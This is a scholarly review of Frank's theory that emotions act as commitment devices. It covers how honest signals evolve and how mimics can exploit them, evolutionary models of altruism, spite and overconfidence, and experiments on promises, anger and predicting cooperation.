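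A theory of such signs must also explain how they began. If nobody yet knew what a blush meant, blushing couldn't attract partners, so selection couldn't have favoured it for that reason. Frank's answer is that the emotions came first and served to control impulses, getting people to accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Visible changes in the body were a side effect of these emotions. Selection refined the changes as a means of communication only after people had gradually learned to associate them with the feelings.

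This order of events would also help explain how honest people reached the one-third threshold. If a conscience already benefited its owner by restraining his impulses, it could have become common before anyone used it to choose partners. By the time people learned to read faces, enough people would have been honest to make the skill worthwhile. This history is possible but not established. It also assumes that the feelings that restrained a person's impulses are the same ones that stop him from cheating a partner he will never meet again.

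### Why mimics should evolve

Once people trust a sign, anyone who can show it without being honest will profit. If everyone trusted it completely, a rare cheat who showed it would earn 6 from each honest partner, while honest people earned 4 from one another. Biologists call this the green-beard problem. In 1964 William Hamilton imagined a gene that gave its carriers a visible feature, the ability to recognise that feature in others, and a tendency to treat those others differently. Richard Dawkins later gave the example of a green beard, with carriers who were kind to anyone who had one. The arrangement lasts only until a mutation produces carriers who have the beard but aren't kind.

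Koliofotis traces this problem to the kinds of people Frank's model leaves out. Honest and dishonest people could each have either the honest sign or the dishonest one, but the model includes only honest people with the honest sign and cheats with the dishonest one. If cheats with the honest sign are added, they drive the honest people to extinction. The biologists Andy Gardner and Stuart West criticised Frank's model for excluding these cheats without justification.

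In the 1987 model, where the signs shown by honest people and cheats overlap, honesty can survive some accidental mimicry but not much more. In the simplified version, cheats show the sign 20% of the time. If that rose to 30%, honesty would be an advantage only when at least 60% of people were already honest. At 35%, honest people would not come out ahead whatever their share of the population, even though they would still show the sign more than twice as often as cheats.

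Joseph Heath and Catherine Rioux pointed out in 2018 that an honest person's descendants could become mimics by keeping the blush and losing the disposition to cooperate, which is easier than evolving a blush from nothing. Frank's point about complexity makes it unlikely that a cheat would acquire the whole system by chance, but it doesn't rule out losing part of it.

Koliofotis answers on Frank's behalf that the sign and the honest conduct have a common cause. Sympathy both moves a person to cooperate and produces the expression that others see. If a mutation removes the cooperation by removing the sympathy, the expression goes too, and other people can recognise the mutant as a cheat. Koliofotis calls this the red-beard explanation because the emotion behind the sign and the conduct evolves, rather than a bare link between the two. A mutation that removed the emotion, the sign and the conduct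 together wouldn't spread, since people with the emotion earn more than people without it.

Biologists call an act altruistic if it lowers the actor's own lifetime reproduction and raises someone else's. Gardner and West read Frank's honesty as altruistic in this sense. On Koliofotis's reading, an honest person loses out in a particular deal but benefits overall because honesty brings better partners, so biologists would class it as mutually beneficial.

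The defence succeeds only if selection can't separate the expression from the conduct. Koliofotis considers whether the brain might produce them by two different mechanisms, so that one could change without the other. He replies that evolution usually modifies what is already there, so even two mechanisms would probably share parts, and a change to one might well affect the other. But this doesn't rule out a mutation that changes only one of them.

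A mimic could also have the emotion, but too little of it. Suppose that one trustee's guilt in the trust game is worth 1.1, just enough to keep him honest, and another's is worth 0.9. Both have the same mechanism and both blush, but the first honours trust and earns 2 while the second betrays it and earns 3. Unless trusters can tell the two apart, selection would then favour guilt slightly too weak to prevent betrayal. Trusters might respond by trusting only people with much stronger signs, which would favour stronger guilt again. Koliofotis accepts that a sign can be more or less clear, and a common cause doesn't determine where such a contest would end.

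In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) rejects the idea that people reliably reveal their dispositions in their faces, which he says game theorists call the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. He notes that Charles Darwin considered and rejected the same idea, and that any newspaper is full of successful deceit. Those newspaper stories are weaker evidence than he suggests, because Frank's model also includes successful cheats. In the example with a scrutiny cost of 1, cheats make up a quarter of the population and do as well as everyone else. Evidence that cheats do better than honest people on average would count against Frank. Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) report such a result in *Altruists with Green Beards*. In their laboratory experiment, people predicted each other's choices better than chance, but selfish players still earned more.

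Collins doubts that emotions are hard to fake, since many psychopaths can appear trustworthy. He suggests that cheats may remain uncommon because people eventually find them out and then refuse to deal with them. If so, reputation matters more than emotional signs. But a selfish person with enough foresight would also protect his reputation, so this account explains honest behaviour but not why anyone has a conscience.

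### Are emotions commitments or signals?

In *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, Ross and Dumouchel (2004) object to the game theory behind Frank's account as well as its psychology. They argue that Frank, especially in later revisions of his theory, must be read as endorsing constrained maximisation, David Gauthier's rule of keeping agreements with like-minded people even when breaking them would bring a greater gain. They accept Ken Binmore's 1994 criticism that games whose players follow this rule make no consistent mathematical sense.

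The difficulty comes from what the payoffs in a game represent. Economists usually treat them as utilities, which summarize what a person would choose, all things considered. On this view, a player who cooperates in what looks like a prisoner's dilemma must prefer cooperating, so the game was never a prisoner's dilemma for him. In a real prisoner's dilemma, he prefers to cheat whatever his partner does, and knowing more about his partner can't change that.

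This is a strong objection to Gauthier, but it applies less clearly to Frank's original model, where the 4, 2, 6 and 0 are material payoffs, not utilities. Suppose that guilt makes the 6 from cheating an honest partner worth only 3 to someone, compared with 4 for cooperating. He feels no guilt about cheating a cheat, so he still prefers 2 to 0 when his partner cheats. He therefore wants to do whatever his partner does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and it is consistent with ordinary utility maximisation.

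Ross and Dumouchel accept that emotions can serve as commitment devices in assurance games, though not in prisoner's dilemmas, so they are closer to Frank than they first appear. Frank's honest people are in a prisoner's dilemma if the game is described by its material payoffs, but in an assurance game if it is described by what they want, and they cooperate. The objection that Frank needs Gauthier's rule applies only where he relies on people who still want to cheat but don't.

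The disagreement about psychology is harder to settle. Frank treats an emotion as something inside a person that the face may reveal. Ross and Dumouchel reject this as muddled everyday psychology. They argue that emotions are social signals that, like words, get their meaning from culturally evolved conventions. On their account, these signals help people settle which game they are playing. Two friends who open a restaurant, for instance, might treat it as a shared project or as a series of bargains in which each looks after himself. Either could work if both understood it the same way, and a show of warmth or offence can help them see which it is. *Emotions, Signalling and Strategic Coordination*, a conference paper, takes a similar position and adds that the signals are especially useful in bargaining, where they show how strongly someone wants something.

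Frank replied in the same journal that year with a defence of sincerity detection, the ability to tell whether people really have the feelings they show. Ross and Dumouchel answered in *Sincerity is Just Consistency*. Frank's position requires sincerity to be a fact about a person that others can detect before that person acts. If sincerity were only consistent behaviour, people could judge it only from someone's record, and a stranger without one could not show it.

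Frank had also proposed a rule for bringing such feelings into economics, which Frank (2005) calls the "adaptive standard of rationality." An economist may assume that people have tastes beyond narrow self-interest only if he can plausibly show that these tastes don't hamper them in competing for resources. The rule treats a conscience as a taste rather than a different way of deciding, which is the best answer to the charge that Frank's theory depends on Gauthier's. Frank's own model meets this standard only if mimics stay rare or people can recognise enough of them.

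Ross and Dumouchel's account has a similar gap. A convention works well when both people want to understand each other, but a selfish partner wants the other to misunderstand him. He could learn the conventional signs of warmth, use them to start the restaurant and then falsify the accounts. A shared convention can't by itself make those signs informative about what he will do later. The account also doesn't explain why someone who has cheated in secret would feel guilty when there is nobody to signal to.

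The facial evidence is mixed as well. Many researchers think that joy, fear, surprise, anger, sadness and disgust have characteristic expressions across human groups, which suggests that those expressions aren't just local conventions. But guilt isn't on that list, and Frank's honest partner needs guilt or something like it. Koliofotis considers it an open question which emotions have distinct outward signs and whether people can recognise them better than chance.

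## When does selection favour preferences that differ from fitness?

Selection can favour a preference that differs from fitness if other people notice it and treat its owner better as a result. Economists use the indirect evolutionary approach to work out when this happens. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, trace the approach's influence to a 1992 paper by Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari.

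In ordinary evolutionary game theory, individuals inherit an action, such as "always cheat," and actions with higher material payoffs spread. In Güth and Yaari's method, individuals instead inherit preferences, either genetically or by learning their parents' values, and choose the actions that best suit them. The material payoffs from those actions determine which preferences become more common. Güth and Yaari used this method to show that a preference for reciprocity can be stable if players know each other's preferences, and in 1998 Güth and Hartmut Kliemt showed the same for trustworthiness.

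*On the Evolution of Preferences* (Gamba, 2011) describes the approach as a fast process inside a slow one. In the fast process, preferences stay fixed while people adjust to one another until nobody wants to change what he is doing, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. In the slow process, the mix of preferences changes as some people do materially better than others. To test a preference, economists imagine that everyone has it, add a few newcomers with a different preference, let everybody adjust, and compare average material payoffs. The preference is evolutionarily stable if the newcomers earn less.

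### An altruist among selfish partners

Helmut Bester and Güth (1998) and Alex Possajennikov (2000) applied the method to a game that Alger and Weibull retell. It can represent two people working on a joint project, each of whom chooses how much effort to put in. If one puts in *x* and her partner *y*, her material payoff is

*x*(*m* + *ey* − *x*).

Here *m* is the basic return on her effort, and *e* measures how much her partner's effort adds to that return. If *m* is 1 and *e* is 0.5, a selfish person who expects *y* from her partner earns most by putting in 0.5 + 0.25*y*. Two selfish partners therefore settle at 2/3 each and earn 0.444 each. If both put in 1, they would earn 0.5 each, but either could get 0.563 by cutting back to 0.75.

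Suppose a newcomer wants to maximise her own payoff plus α times her partner's. α is the same kind of weight as the *a* that separated benevolent from malevolent players in the trust and theft games. If her α is 1/3, she puts in 0.5 + *y*/3, which is more than a selfish person would.

If her selfish partner knows this, he expects her to work hard. Her effort raises the return on his, so he works harder too. She puts in 0.727 and he puts in 0.682, and she earns 0.446, slightly more than selfish people earn with each other. If he doesn't know, he stays at 0.667. She puts in 0.722 and earns only 0.441, because she puts in extra effort and he doesn't work harder in return.

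The test must also check whether a selfish newcomer can earn more than the altruists around him. Two altruists put in 0.75 each and earn 0.469 each. A selfish newcomer earns 0.465 if the altruists recognise him, because they work less hard with someone who holds back. If they mistake him for an altruist, they still put in 0.75 and he earns 0.473.

| Newcomer | Everyone else | Others earn | Newcomer earns if recognised | Newcomer earns if not |
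|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | Selfish | 0.444 | 0.446 | 0.441 |
| Selfish | Altruists | 0.469 | 0.465 | 0.473 |

When people can tell what their partners want, therefore, altruists can invade a selfish population and selfish people can't invade an altruistic one. The reverse is true when people can't tell.

Alger and Weibull stress that the altruist doesn't succeed by meeting other altruists. While she is rare, almost everyone she meets is selfish, and she gains because they behave differently with her. Her partner gains even more, earning 0.465. This doesn't hold her back in a large population, because hardly any of the selfish people she competes with ever meet her. But it would in a small group, and if everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, a lone altruist earns more than the average selfish person only in a group of at least 13.

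The weight of 1/3 comes from balancing a cost against a benefit. Consider two altruists who both put in *x*. Each already works harder than is materially best for her, so a little more effort would cost her α*ex* per unit if her partner didn't react. But for each unit she adds, he adds (1 + α)*e*/2 units, and each of those is worth *ex* to her. If the benefit is larger than the cost, a slightly more altruistic newcomer does better than the rest, and if it is smaller, a slightly less altruistic one does. The weight is stable where the two are equal:

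α = (1 + α)*e*/2, so α = *e*/(2 − *e*).

With *e* at 0.5, this gives an α of 1/3. Bester and Güth write the weights as shares that add up to one, so their stable altruist gives three quarters of the weight to her own payoff and one quarter to her partner's. Caring more would lower her material payoff. Among people whose α is 1/3, someone who valued her partner's payoff as much as her own would earn 0.45, while the others would earn 0.469 with each other.

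If *e* is 0, the stable weight is also 0. Neither person's effort then affects the other, so there is no behaviour to influence and any departure from selfishness only reduces fitness.

### Spite can be a commitment too

When *e* is negative, the stable weight α is negative too. Suppose *e* is −0.5 and two traders sell in the same market, where each one's sales lower the price for both. Two selfish traders earn 0.16 each. The stable α is −0.2, so a trader would give up a little of his own income to reduce his rival's. This spiteful trader sells more than a selfish one because he likes reducing his rival's income. A selfish rival who knows this expects a lower price and sells less, which leaves more of the market to the spiteful trader. He earns 0.1607, so spite spreads. But when both traders are spiteful, each earns 0.156, less than if both were selfish.

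Bester and Güth missed this case because they allowed only weights from pure selfishness to full altruism. When *e* was negative, their calculation therefore gave pure selfishness. Friedel Bolle and Possajennikov pointed this out in 2000.

Kindness and spite therefore both spread because they change what a partner or rival does. The approach suggests that goodwill should be common where people's efforts support each other and ill will where they compete, so it gives no reason to expect that evolution made people nicer in general.

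### Why a slight distortion nearly always helps

Preferences can depart from fitness in many ways besides altruism and spite. In *What to Maximize If You Must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002) study games in which players can vary their actions by small amounts and can see each other's preferences. They prove that in almost every such game, and for almost every kind of distortion, a player with some of that distortion does better than one with none. A population therefore can't settle into a state where everyone maximises fitness.

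Their explanation separates a distortion's effect on its owner's behaviour, which lowers her payoff, from its effect on how others respond. A selfish player is already at the top of her payoff curve, where the curve is flat, so a small step away lowers her payoff very little. In the project game, an altruist whose partner doesn't notice her altruism loses α²/36, which is about 0.0003 if α is 0.1 and a hundredth of that if α is 0.01. The gain from her partner's response is roughly proportional to α. With an α of 0.01, her net gain when her partner knows is about 0.00015, over fifty times what she would lose if he didn't.

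The same payoff formula also applies to overconfidence. A player who overestimates the return on each unit of her effort will work harder, and her partner or rival responds to the extra effort just as he would if it came from altruism or spite. The population settles at people who overestimate the basic return of 1 by about 0.09 in the project game and about 0.05 in the market game.

*The Dynamic Evolution of Preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2005) shows that in a more restricted set of games, the whole population converges on one level of a distortion, even if every level was present at the start. It also shows that this distortion pushes a player's action in whichever direction gets the other player to do something helpful. On the joint project, working harder encourages the partner to work harder. In the market, selling more discourages the rival from selling. Overconfidence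 pushes the right way in both cases, altruism only in the project, and spite only in the market. With household chores, each person benefits from the other's work but does less when the other does more, so selection favours people known to dislike housework.

This is a strong argument against assuming that evolution must have made people selfish, but it explains little about any particular emotion. The same game can favour altruism or overconfidence, depending on which arises by mutation. The theorem also doesn't cover all-or-nothing choices. In the trust game, a trustee with guilt worth 0.1 still betrays, just as he would with none, so a conscience could not have spread in that game by growing gradually from nothing.

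### The secret handshake

All these results assume that only certain preferences can arise. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) instead allowed any preference over the outcomes of a game. They found that if people can see each other's preferences, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient. An outcome is efficient if the two players could not get a higher material payoff by both switching to the same alternative strategy.

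The reasoning goes back to what the economist Arthur Robson called the secret handshake in 1990. Herold and Kuzmics (2009) explain it this way in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*. A few newcomers enter a population that is stuck in an inefficient outcome, and they recognise one another by a sign that the residents don't notice. A newcomer acts like a resident when she meets one, so she earns the same as residents do, but she plays efficiently and earns more when she meets another newcomer. Her average is therefore higher than a resident's, however rarely newcomers meet.

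In Frank's joint venture, for example, everyone in a selfish population cheats and earns 2, though honest partners would earn 4 each. Now suppose some newcomers want to do whatever their partner does, as people do when guilt turns Frank's game into an assurance game. They cheat with selfish residents and earn 2, but they can be honest with each other and earn 4. If they are 1% of the population, they average 2.02, while the residents still earn 2.

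In Dekel and his colleagues' model, the handshake doesn't have to be secret. Residents can see that a newcomer is different, but they care only about what happens in the game, so they have no reason to treat her differently as long as she acts as a resident would.

The same argument shows that the altruists in the project game, who earn 0.469 when they could earn 0.5, can be invaded. A newcomer who wants only to match her partner's effort settles at 0.75 with an altruist, like everyone else. Two such matchers can settle at 1 each and earn 0.5, so they invade. Once they are common, no visible newcomer can beat them, because anyone who holds back gets a partner who does the same. Selection therefore favours a preference that responds to what the other person does over a fixed amount of kindness. Hirshleifer's contrast between affections and passions suggested the same conclusion.

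But matchers could also settle at some lower level and gain nothing. The handshake shows that an inefficient outcome can be invaded, but the invaders may not find the better one. Efficient populations can be invaded too. In some games, a newcomer known always to fight can invade one because others back down.

Herold and Kuzmics get a very different result by letting preferences depend on who the other person is, as well as on what happens in the game. Suppose that residents of Frank's world are honest with each other half the time, which gives them 3 each on average, and that they enjoy hurting anyone who isn't one of them. They always cheat newcomers, who get at most 2 from them. Since newcomers meet mostly residents, they die out, even if they would earn 4 with each other. Herold and Kuzmics prove that almost any outcome can be stable in this way, provided that both players get the same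 payoff and that it is higher than what a hostile partner could limit them to.

This makes visible preferences a less reliable route to cooperation than Dekel and his colleagues' result suggests. Hostility to outsiders can protect a bad arrangement as well as a good one. People seem to care who they are dealing with. Herold and Kuzmics cite experiments in which players respond differently to the same offer depending on why they think it was made.

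### When nobody can tell what others want

If preferences are hidden, a newcomer can't change how others treat her, because they don't know she is different. She can only respond to what the residents already do. A selfish newcomer chooses the response that is materially best for her, so no other newcomer can do better. If the residents aren't already responding to each other in the materially best way, she does better than they do, as the mimic does by exploiting Frank's honest people.

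Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 2001 that when preferences are hidden, selection favours those that coincide with material payoffs. In the same year, Ely and Yilankaya showed that any stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs, and Dekel and his colleagues confirmed this in their more general model. So people whose preferences are hidden end up acting as selfish people would, though they needn't be selfish. Someone who loves honesty for its own sake does as well as a selfish person when honesty is already in both their material interests, so selection favours neither.

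The result depends on a large population whose members meet at random. In a small population, spite can evolve even if nobody can see it, because harming a competitor improves one's relative position (Heller and Mohlin, 2019, *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*). If people tend to meet others of their own type, selection can favour a partly moral preference that Alger and Weibull call *Homo moralis*.

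Gamba also questions the assumption that people eventually learn how others behave. In her example, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or pass. If the first player stops at once, she gets 1 and the second gets 0. If she passes and he stops, she gets 0 and he gets 2. If he passes too, she can take 3 and leave him 1, or take 2 and leave him 4. Altruists, who want the largest total, always pass, and the first player ends by taking 2 and leaving 4. Selfish players who expect others to be selfish too stop at the first opportunity, so they never find out what the other player would have done if they had passed.

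If half the population is altruistic and each player is equally likely to move first or second, altruists average 1.5 and these selfish players average 1. Altruism spreads whenever altruists are more than a quarter of the population, even though nobody can see who is altruistic. But a selfish player who tried passing would discover that altruists also pass and are generous at the end, and he could use this knowledge to average 1.75 in the same population. Gamba's altruists therefore survive only if selfish people stay ignorant, which seems unlikely in a game that people play all the time.

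### How much do others have to see?

Real people recognise each other's preferences only some of the time. With an α of 1/3, the altruist in the project game gains 0.0018 when a selfish partner recognises her and loses 0.0031 when he doesn't, so she needs him to recognise her in at least 63% of meetings to avoid a net loss. With an α of 0.1, she needs only 19%, because she loses much less when he doesn't recognise her. Imperfect recognition therefore favours weaker altruistic feelings rather than none.

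Heifetz and colleagues find the same pattern for overconfidence when preferences are only partly observable. In the project game, the stable level of overconfidence falls from about 0.09 to 0.045 if players can see each other's preferences in half of all meetings, and it reaches zero only if they never can. Overconfidence also persists if players always see each other's preferences but with some random error.

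Dekel and his colleagues' results also hold near the two extremes. If people can almost always see each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes can be stable, and if they almost never can, only Nash equilibria can be stable. In Frank's game, no outcome is both efficient and a Nash equilibrium, since honesty isn't an equilibrium in material payoffs and mutual cheating isn't efficient.

These models still treat the visibility of preferences as fixed, an assumption Robson and Larry Samuelson objected to in 2011. Tightened lips or a flash of the eyes may reveal a person's feelings, but these signs and their connection to the feelings also evolved, so mimics could evolve that show the signs without having the feelings. Robson and Samuelson concluded that the indirect evolutionary approach would remain incomplete until preferences, the signals of those preferences and the reactions to the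 signals all evolve within the same model.

Heifetz and colleagues had already let signals evolve in one example. Each person inherits both an actual and an apparent degree of overconfidence, and loses fitness equal to *c* times the square of the difference between the two. Their reason for this loss, taken from Frank, is that someone who could control the bodily signs of emotion would also react more slowly to a predator or an enemy.

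People in this model come to look more overconfident than they are. With the project game's numbers and a *c* of 1, their real overconfidence settles at 0.072 and their apparent overconfidence at 0.090. If faking is ten times easier, apparent overconfidence barely changes, to 0.089, but real overconfidence drops to 0.026. A population could therefore show strong feelings long after selection had removed most of the real feeling. This makes it hard to infer the strength of a commitment from the strength of its display.

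### Evolving liars

In Heller and Mohlin's model, the ability to deceive evolves alongside preferences. Each person has preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication. Higher levels reduce fitness, because brains use energy or because learning to manipulate people takes time away from learning other skills. When two people of different levels meet, the cleverer one has some chance of deceiving the other. If the deception succeeds, the deceiver sees the other person's preferences and can make her believe anything about what he will do. If it fails, or if their levels are equal, both see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium based on them.

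Their main result is that in nearly all games, only efficient play can still be stable. The reason is again the secret handshake. If people of some level play inefficiently with each other, a newcomer with the same preferences and level can play efficiently with her own kind and copy them when she meets anyone else.

Whether efficient play is stable depends on what a liar can gain. Heller and Mohlin define the *deviation gain* as the most that a player could add to his payoff by departing from the efficient outcome. The *effective cost of deception* is the fitness cost of a level divided by the chance that someone at that level deceives someone at the lowest level, or the smallest such ratio if several levels are possible. As long as a player can also punish a partner by holding him below the efficient payoff, the efficient outcome is stable if and only if the deviation gain is smaller than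 the effective cost of deception.

In Frank's game, cheating an honest partner brings 6 instead of 4, so the deviation gain is 2. Suppose that everybody is on the lowest level and honest with honest partners, and that two kinds of liar could appear.

| Liar | Fitness cost | Chance of deceiving | Cost ÷ chance | Liar earns | Others earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 0.5 | 20% | 2.5 | 3.9 | 4 |
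| Skilled | 0.9 | 50% | 1.8 | 4.1 | 4 |

Both liars cooperate when they fail to deceive, so they get 4 when they fail and 6 when they succeed. The clumsy liar adds 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 to his payoff at a cost of 0.5, so he can't invade an honest population. The skilled liar adds 1 at a cost of 0.9, so he can. The effective cost of deception is then 1.8, which is less than the gain of 2, so honesty isn't stable. Mutual cheating isn't stable either, so the population never settles.

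This supports Frank's view that honest signs last only if they are hard enough to fake, and it shows that the difficulty of faking must outweigh the temptation in the particular game. The same conscience could last among people who trade small favours and disappear when they start to trade in land. Frank's model leaves some cheats among the honest, but in nearly all of Heller and Mohlin's games a stable population contains no liars, since everyone is on the lowest level. Liars of different skill can coexist in special cases such as rock-paper-scissors, where one player can only win what the other loses.

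This only partly meets Robson and Samuelson's demand. Heller and Mohlin model a general ability to deceive and to avoid being deceived, not blushes or other signs. They also assume that people at the same level see each other's preferences perfectly and without effort, and they acknowledge that the efficiency result depends heavily on what happens in meetings without deception. The handshake would be much less reliable if two ordinary people often misread each other.

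### Choosing whom to deal with

All these models match people at random. Frank's honest people, by contrast, look for honest partners and avoid the rest. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, extend this idea to a much wider range of preferences. In their model, people can leave a partner whenever they and someone else would both be better off together, and partners can only make agreements that neither wants to break.

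Wang and Wu first assume that everyone can see what everyone else wants. Selfish people can still do badly, because in a game like Frank's the only agreement they can keep with each other is to cheat, which gives them 2 each. People who care only about the total payoff, whom Wang and Wu call efficient types, have a different weakness. Suppose a project produces 8 in total, with 2 going to the partner who does the hard part and 6 to the one who does the easy part. An efficient type is content to do the hard part for a selfish partner every time, because the total is already as large as it can be. But she gets 2 while he gets 6, so selection favours him.

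Wang and Wu identify two kinds of preference that avoid both problems. A *morally constrained selfish* person cares first about efficient play and then about her own payoff. If she were stuck with the hard part, she would leave her partner for someone like herself, and the two could toss a coin for the roles and average 4 each. A *parochial efficient* person gets satisfaction only from dealing with her own kind, and she wants the largest total payoff when she does. Parochial people therefore pair up with each other and play efficiently, so on average they earn at least as much as any rival type.

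When preferences are hidden, only the parochial type keeps this advantage. A morally constrained selfish person with a bad partner can't be sure that a stranger who accepts her offer won't take advantage of her, so she may stay with her current partner. The parochial person gets no satisfaction from an outsider however he behaves, so by her own standards she has nothing to lose. She keeps making offers that appeal to her own kind, and in the end people with such preferences find each other.

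This result differs from those on hidden preferences, in which selfish behaviour always wins, because people here can sort themselves. A newcomer doesn't have to take whichever partner she happens to meet. But Wang and Wu assume that people can change partners without losing anything, which is more plausible for choosing a lunch companion than for choosing someone to run a restaurant with. Their parochial person also cares whether her partner is really one of her own kind, which she can't directly observe. And when character is hard to read, the preference that does best includes no concern for anyone outside the group.

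## Do human emotions in fact work as commitments?

An emotion works as a commitment only if it makes people act against their later interest, others can detect it, and detecting it changes how those others behave. Researchers have tested these claims separately, mostly with students playing games with strangers for small sums. The evidence is good that emotions make people act against their later interest, but mixed on whether others can detect the emotions. People do respond to emotional displays, including acted ones.

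### Promises that cost money to keep

Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg (2006) tested promises in a trust game. If the truster doesn't trust the trustee, each player gets $5. If she does, he can take $14 and leave her with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, which gives her $12 five times out of six and nothing otherwise. Honouring her trust costs him $4, and if she gets nothing, she never learns whether he betrayed her or the roll was unlucky.

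Without messages, 56% of trusters trusted and 44% of trustees chose to roll. When trustees could first write to the truster in their own words, these figures rose to 74% and 67%, even though nothing enforced a promise.

Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by *guilt aversion*. A trustee feels guilty to the extent that he gives the truster less than he thinks she expected, and a promise raises her expectations. Trustees who thought that the truster expected a roll were more likely to roll. But people often assume that others expect them to do what they already intend to do, so this correlation doesn't show that these beliefs caused the choice. Trustees might also just dislike breaking their word.

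Christoph Vanberg (2008) separated these explanations by switching partners. Two players exchanged messages before either knew which of them would make the decision. Vanberg then gave some deciders a new partner, who didn't know about the switch, and let the deciders read the messages that partner had received. Some deciders therefore faced a person who was counting on someone else's promise. They recognised that this person had high expectations, but treated them no better than a person who had received no promise. Deciders were more likely to keep their own promises than promises made by someone else. Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer (2017) found that people kept their own promises more often when the other player had better reason to rely on them, so expectations still matter to someone who has made a promise.

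A promise therefore seems to activate a motive in the person who makes it, as Frank suggested. This fits the commitment theory, because a truster needs to know what this particular trustee will do. It also means experiments without communication probably underestimate how far people can commit themselves.

### Turning down money

The ultimatum game tests anger in a similar way. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often reject very unequal ones.

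Michael Koenigs and Daniel Tranel (2007) gave this game to seven patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that helps regulate emotion. Such patients often seem emotionally flat but lose their temper when frustrated. The seven patients rejected more of the unfair offers than healthy people or patients with damage elsewhere in the brain did. If people rejected offers because they had calculated the benefits of a tough reputation, one would expect this damage to make them reject fewer.

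But the patients may have rejected more offers because the damage made them undervalue money that wasn't in front of them, not because they were angrier. Laura Moretti and colleagues (2009) found that similar patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people only when the money was an abstract amount to be paid later. When they could see the cash and take it immediately, the difference disappeared.

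The same kind of damage also seems to weaken guilt. Ian Krajbich and colleagues (2009) found that six patients with this damage gave away less money than other people and returned less to those who had trusted them. The patients had normal expectations about what others would do, so they seem to have understood the games but cared less about the other player. These groups are very small, but the results suggest that guilt and anger are separate motives, and that people who lose guilt become less trustworthy even if they can still reason about what others will do.

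### Reading a stranger's intentions

Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993) ran the best-known test of whether people can tell who will cooperate. They put 99 students in groups of three and let them talk for half an hour. Each student then played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two and predicted their choices. The students knew about the game before they talked and could promise to cooperate, so those who meant to defect had a reason to hide it.

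About 74% of the choices were cooperative. Players whom others expected to cooperate did so 81% of the time. Those expected to defect did so 57% of the time, compared with 26% for all players. The students had clearly learned something about one another, but their predictions of defection were still wrong in 43% of cases.

*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) describes three new versions of this experiment and combines them with Frank's and two others. It measures accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds of predicting cooperation from a partner who will cooperate, divided by the odds of predicting it from one who will defect. Pure guessing gives a ratio of 1.

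| Experiment | Players | Conversation | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig (2002) | 143 | 10 minutes, in pairs | 2.58 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 60 | 25 minutes, in threes or fours | 0.90 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 84 | 30 minutes, in threes | 2.19 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 158 | 10 to 20 minutes, in pairs or threes | 4.00 |
| All six experiments combined | 702 | 10 to 30 minutes | 2.19 |

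The combined result is better than chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57, but the experiments differ a good deal. Study 1 found no ability to predict, perhaps because its groups were the largest. Of the three new studies, study 3 had the highest ratio, but its players knew their partners would learn what they had chosen, so they may have been judging who cared about their reputation rather than who had a conscience. Without study 3, the combined ratio is 1.99.

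A ratio of 2.19 isn't enough to make honesty the better strategy in every situation. Suppose trusters in the original trust game trust 60% of the trustees who would betray them. With this ratio, they trust about 77% of those who would honour their trust. An honest trustee then averages 0.77 × 2 + 0.23 × 1 = 1.77, while a dishonest one averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. If betrayal brought 2.2 instead of 3, the dishonest trustee would average only 1.72, slightly less than the honest one. So the skill people show after a short talk could make a conscience advantageous when the temptation is small, but not when it is large. People who know each other may predict each other better. Brosig's few acquainted players did so perfectly, although acquainted players in study 1 did no better than chance.

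### Which signs do people read?

David DeSteno and colleagues (2012) looked for signs of trustworthiness. Pairs of strangers talked and then played a game they hadn't been told about, in which each decided how many tokens to give the other. People predicted their partner's choice more accurately after talking face to face than after chatting online. People who crossed their arms, leaned back, and touched their hands and face more often tended to give less.

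DeSteno's team added the four gestures together, so no single one had to predict much. To check whether the gestures themselves influenced people, the team had a humanoid robot make them during a conversation. The robot could make the gestures without also changing its tone or expression, as an actor might have. People expected fewer tokens from the robot when it made these gestures than when it made others.

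The robot experiment shows that people respond to these gestures, but not that the gestures reveal a motive, since a machine with no feelings could produce them. They are also easy to suppress, since anyone can uncross their arms, whereas Frank's blush is credible because it is hard to suppress.

Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, found no sign of this skill. They had 105 students talk in groups of three for ten minutes, then play a prisoner's dilemma they had not been told about. Each could keep $3 or give it to a partner, who would receive double. The students guessed 109 of 206 choices correctly, when chance would have given about 108. Manson and colleagues also counted DeSteno's four gestures, using DeSteno's instructions. Students who made these gestures more often were no more likely to defect, and nobody seemed to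 use the gestures in guessing.

In 87% of cases, students guessed that their partner would make the same choice they had just made. They guessed after choosing, so they may have been justifying their own choices. But that can't explain why people who only watched videos of the conversations also guessed poorly. Viewers who knew about the game in advance performed at chance. Those who didn't know got 228 of 409 guesses right, compared with about 210 expected by chance, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. After Manson and colleagues controlled for the students' own choices, they found that students also tended to expect more cooperation from partners who scored higher on a measure of callousness and manipulation. Such partners resemble the mimics that people must be able to recognise for Frank's theory to work.

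The main difference between the two experiments is that Frank's students knew beforehand what situation they would face, so they could make promises and judge whether their partners meant them. Manson's students had to infer from small talk how a stranger would behave in a situation neither had thought about. If making a promise triggers the motive to keep it, they may have had little to detect.

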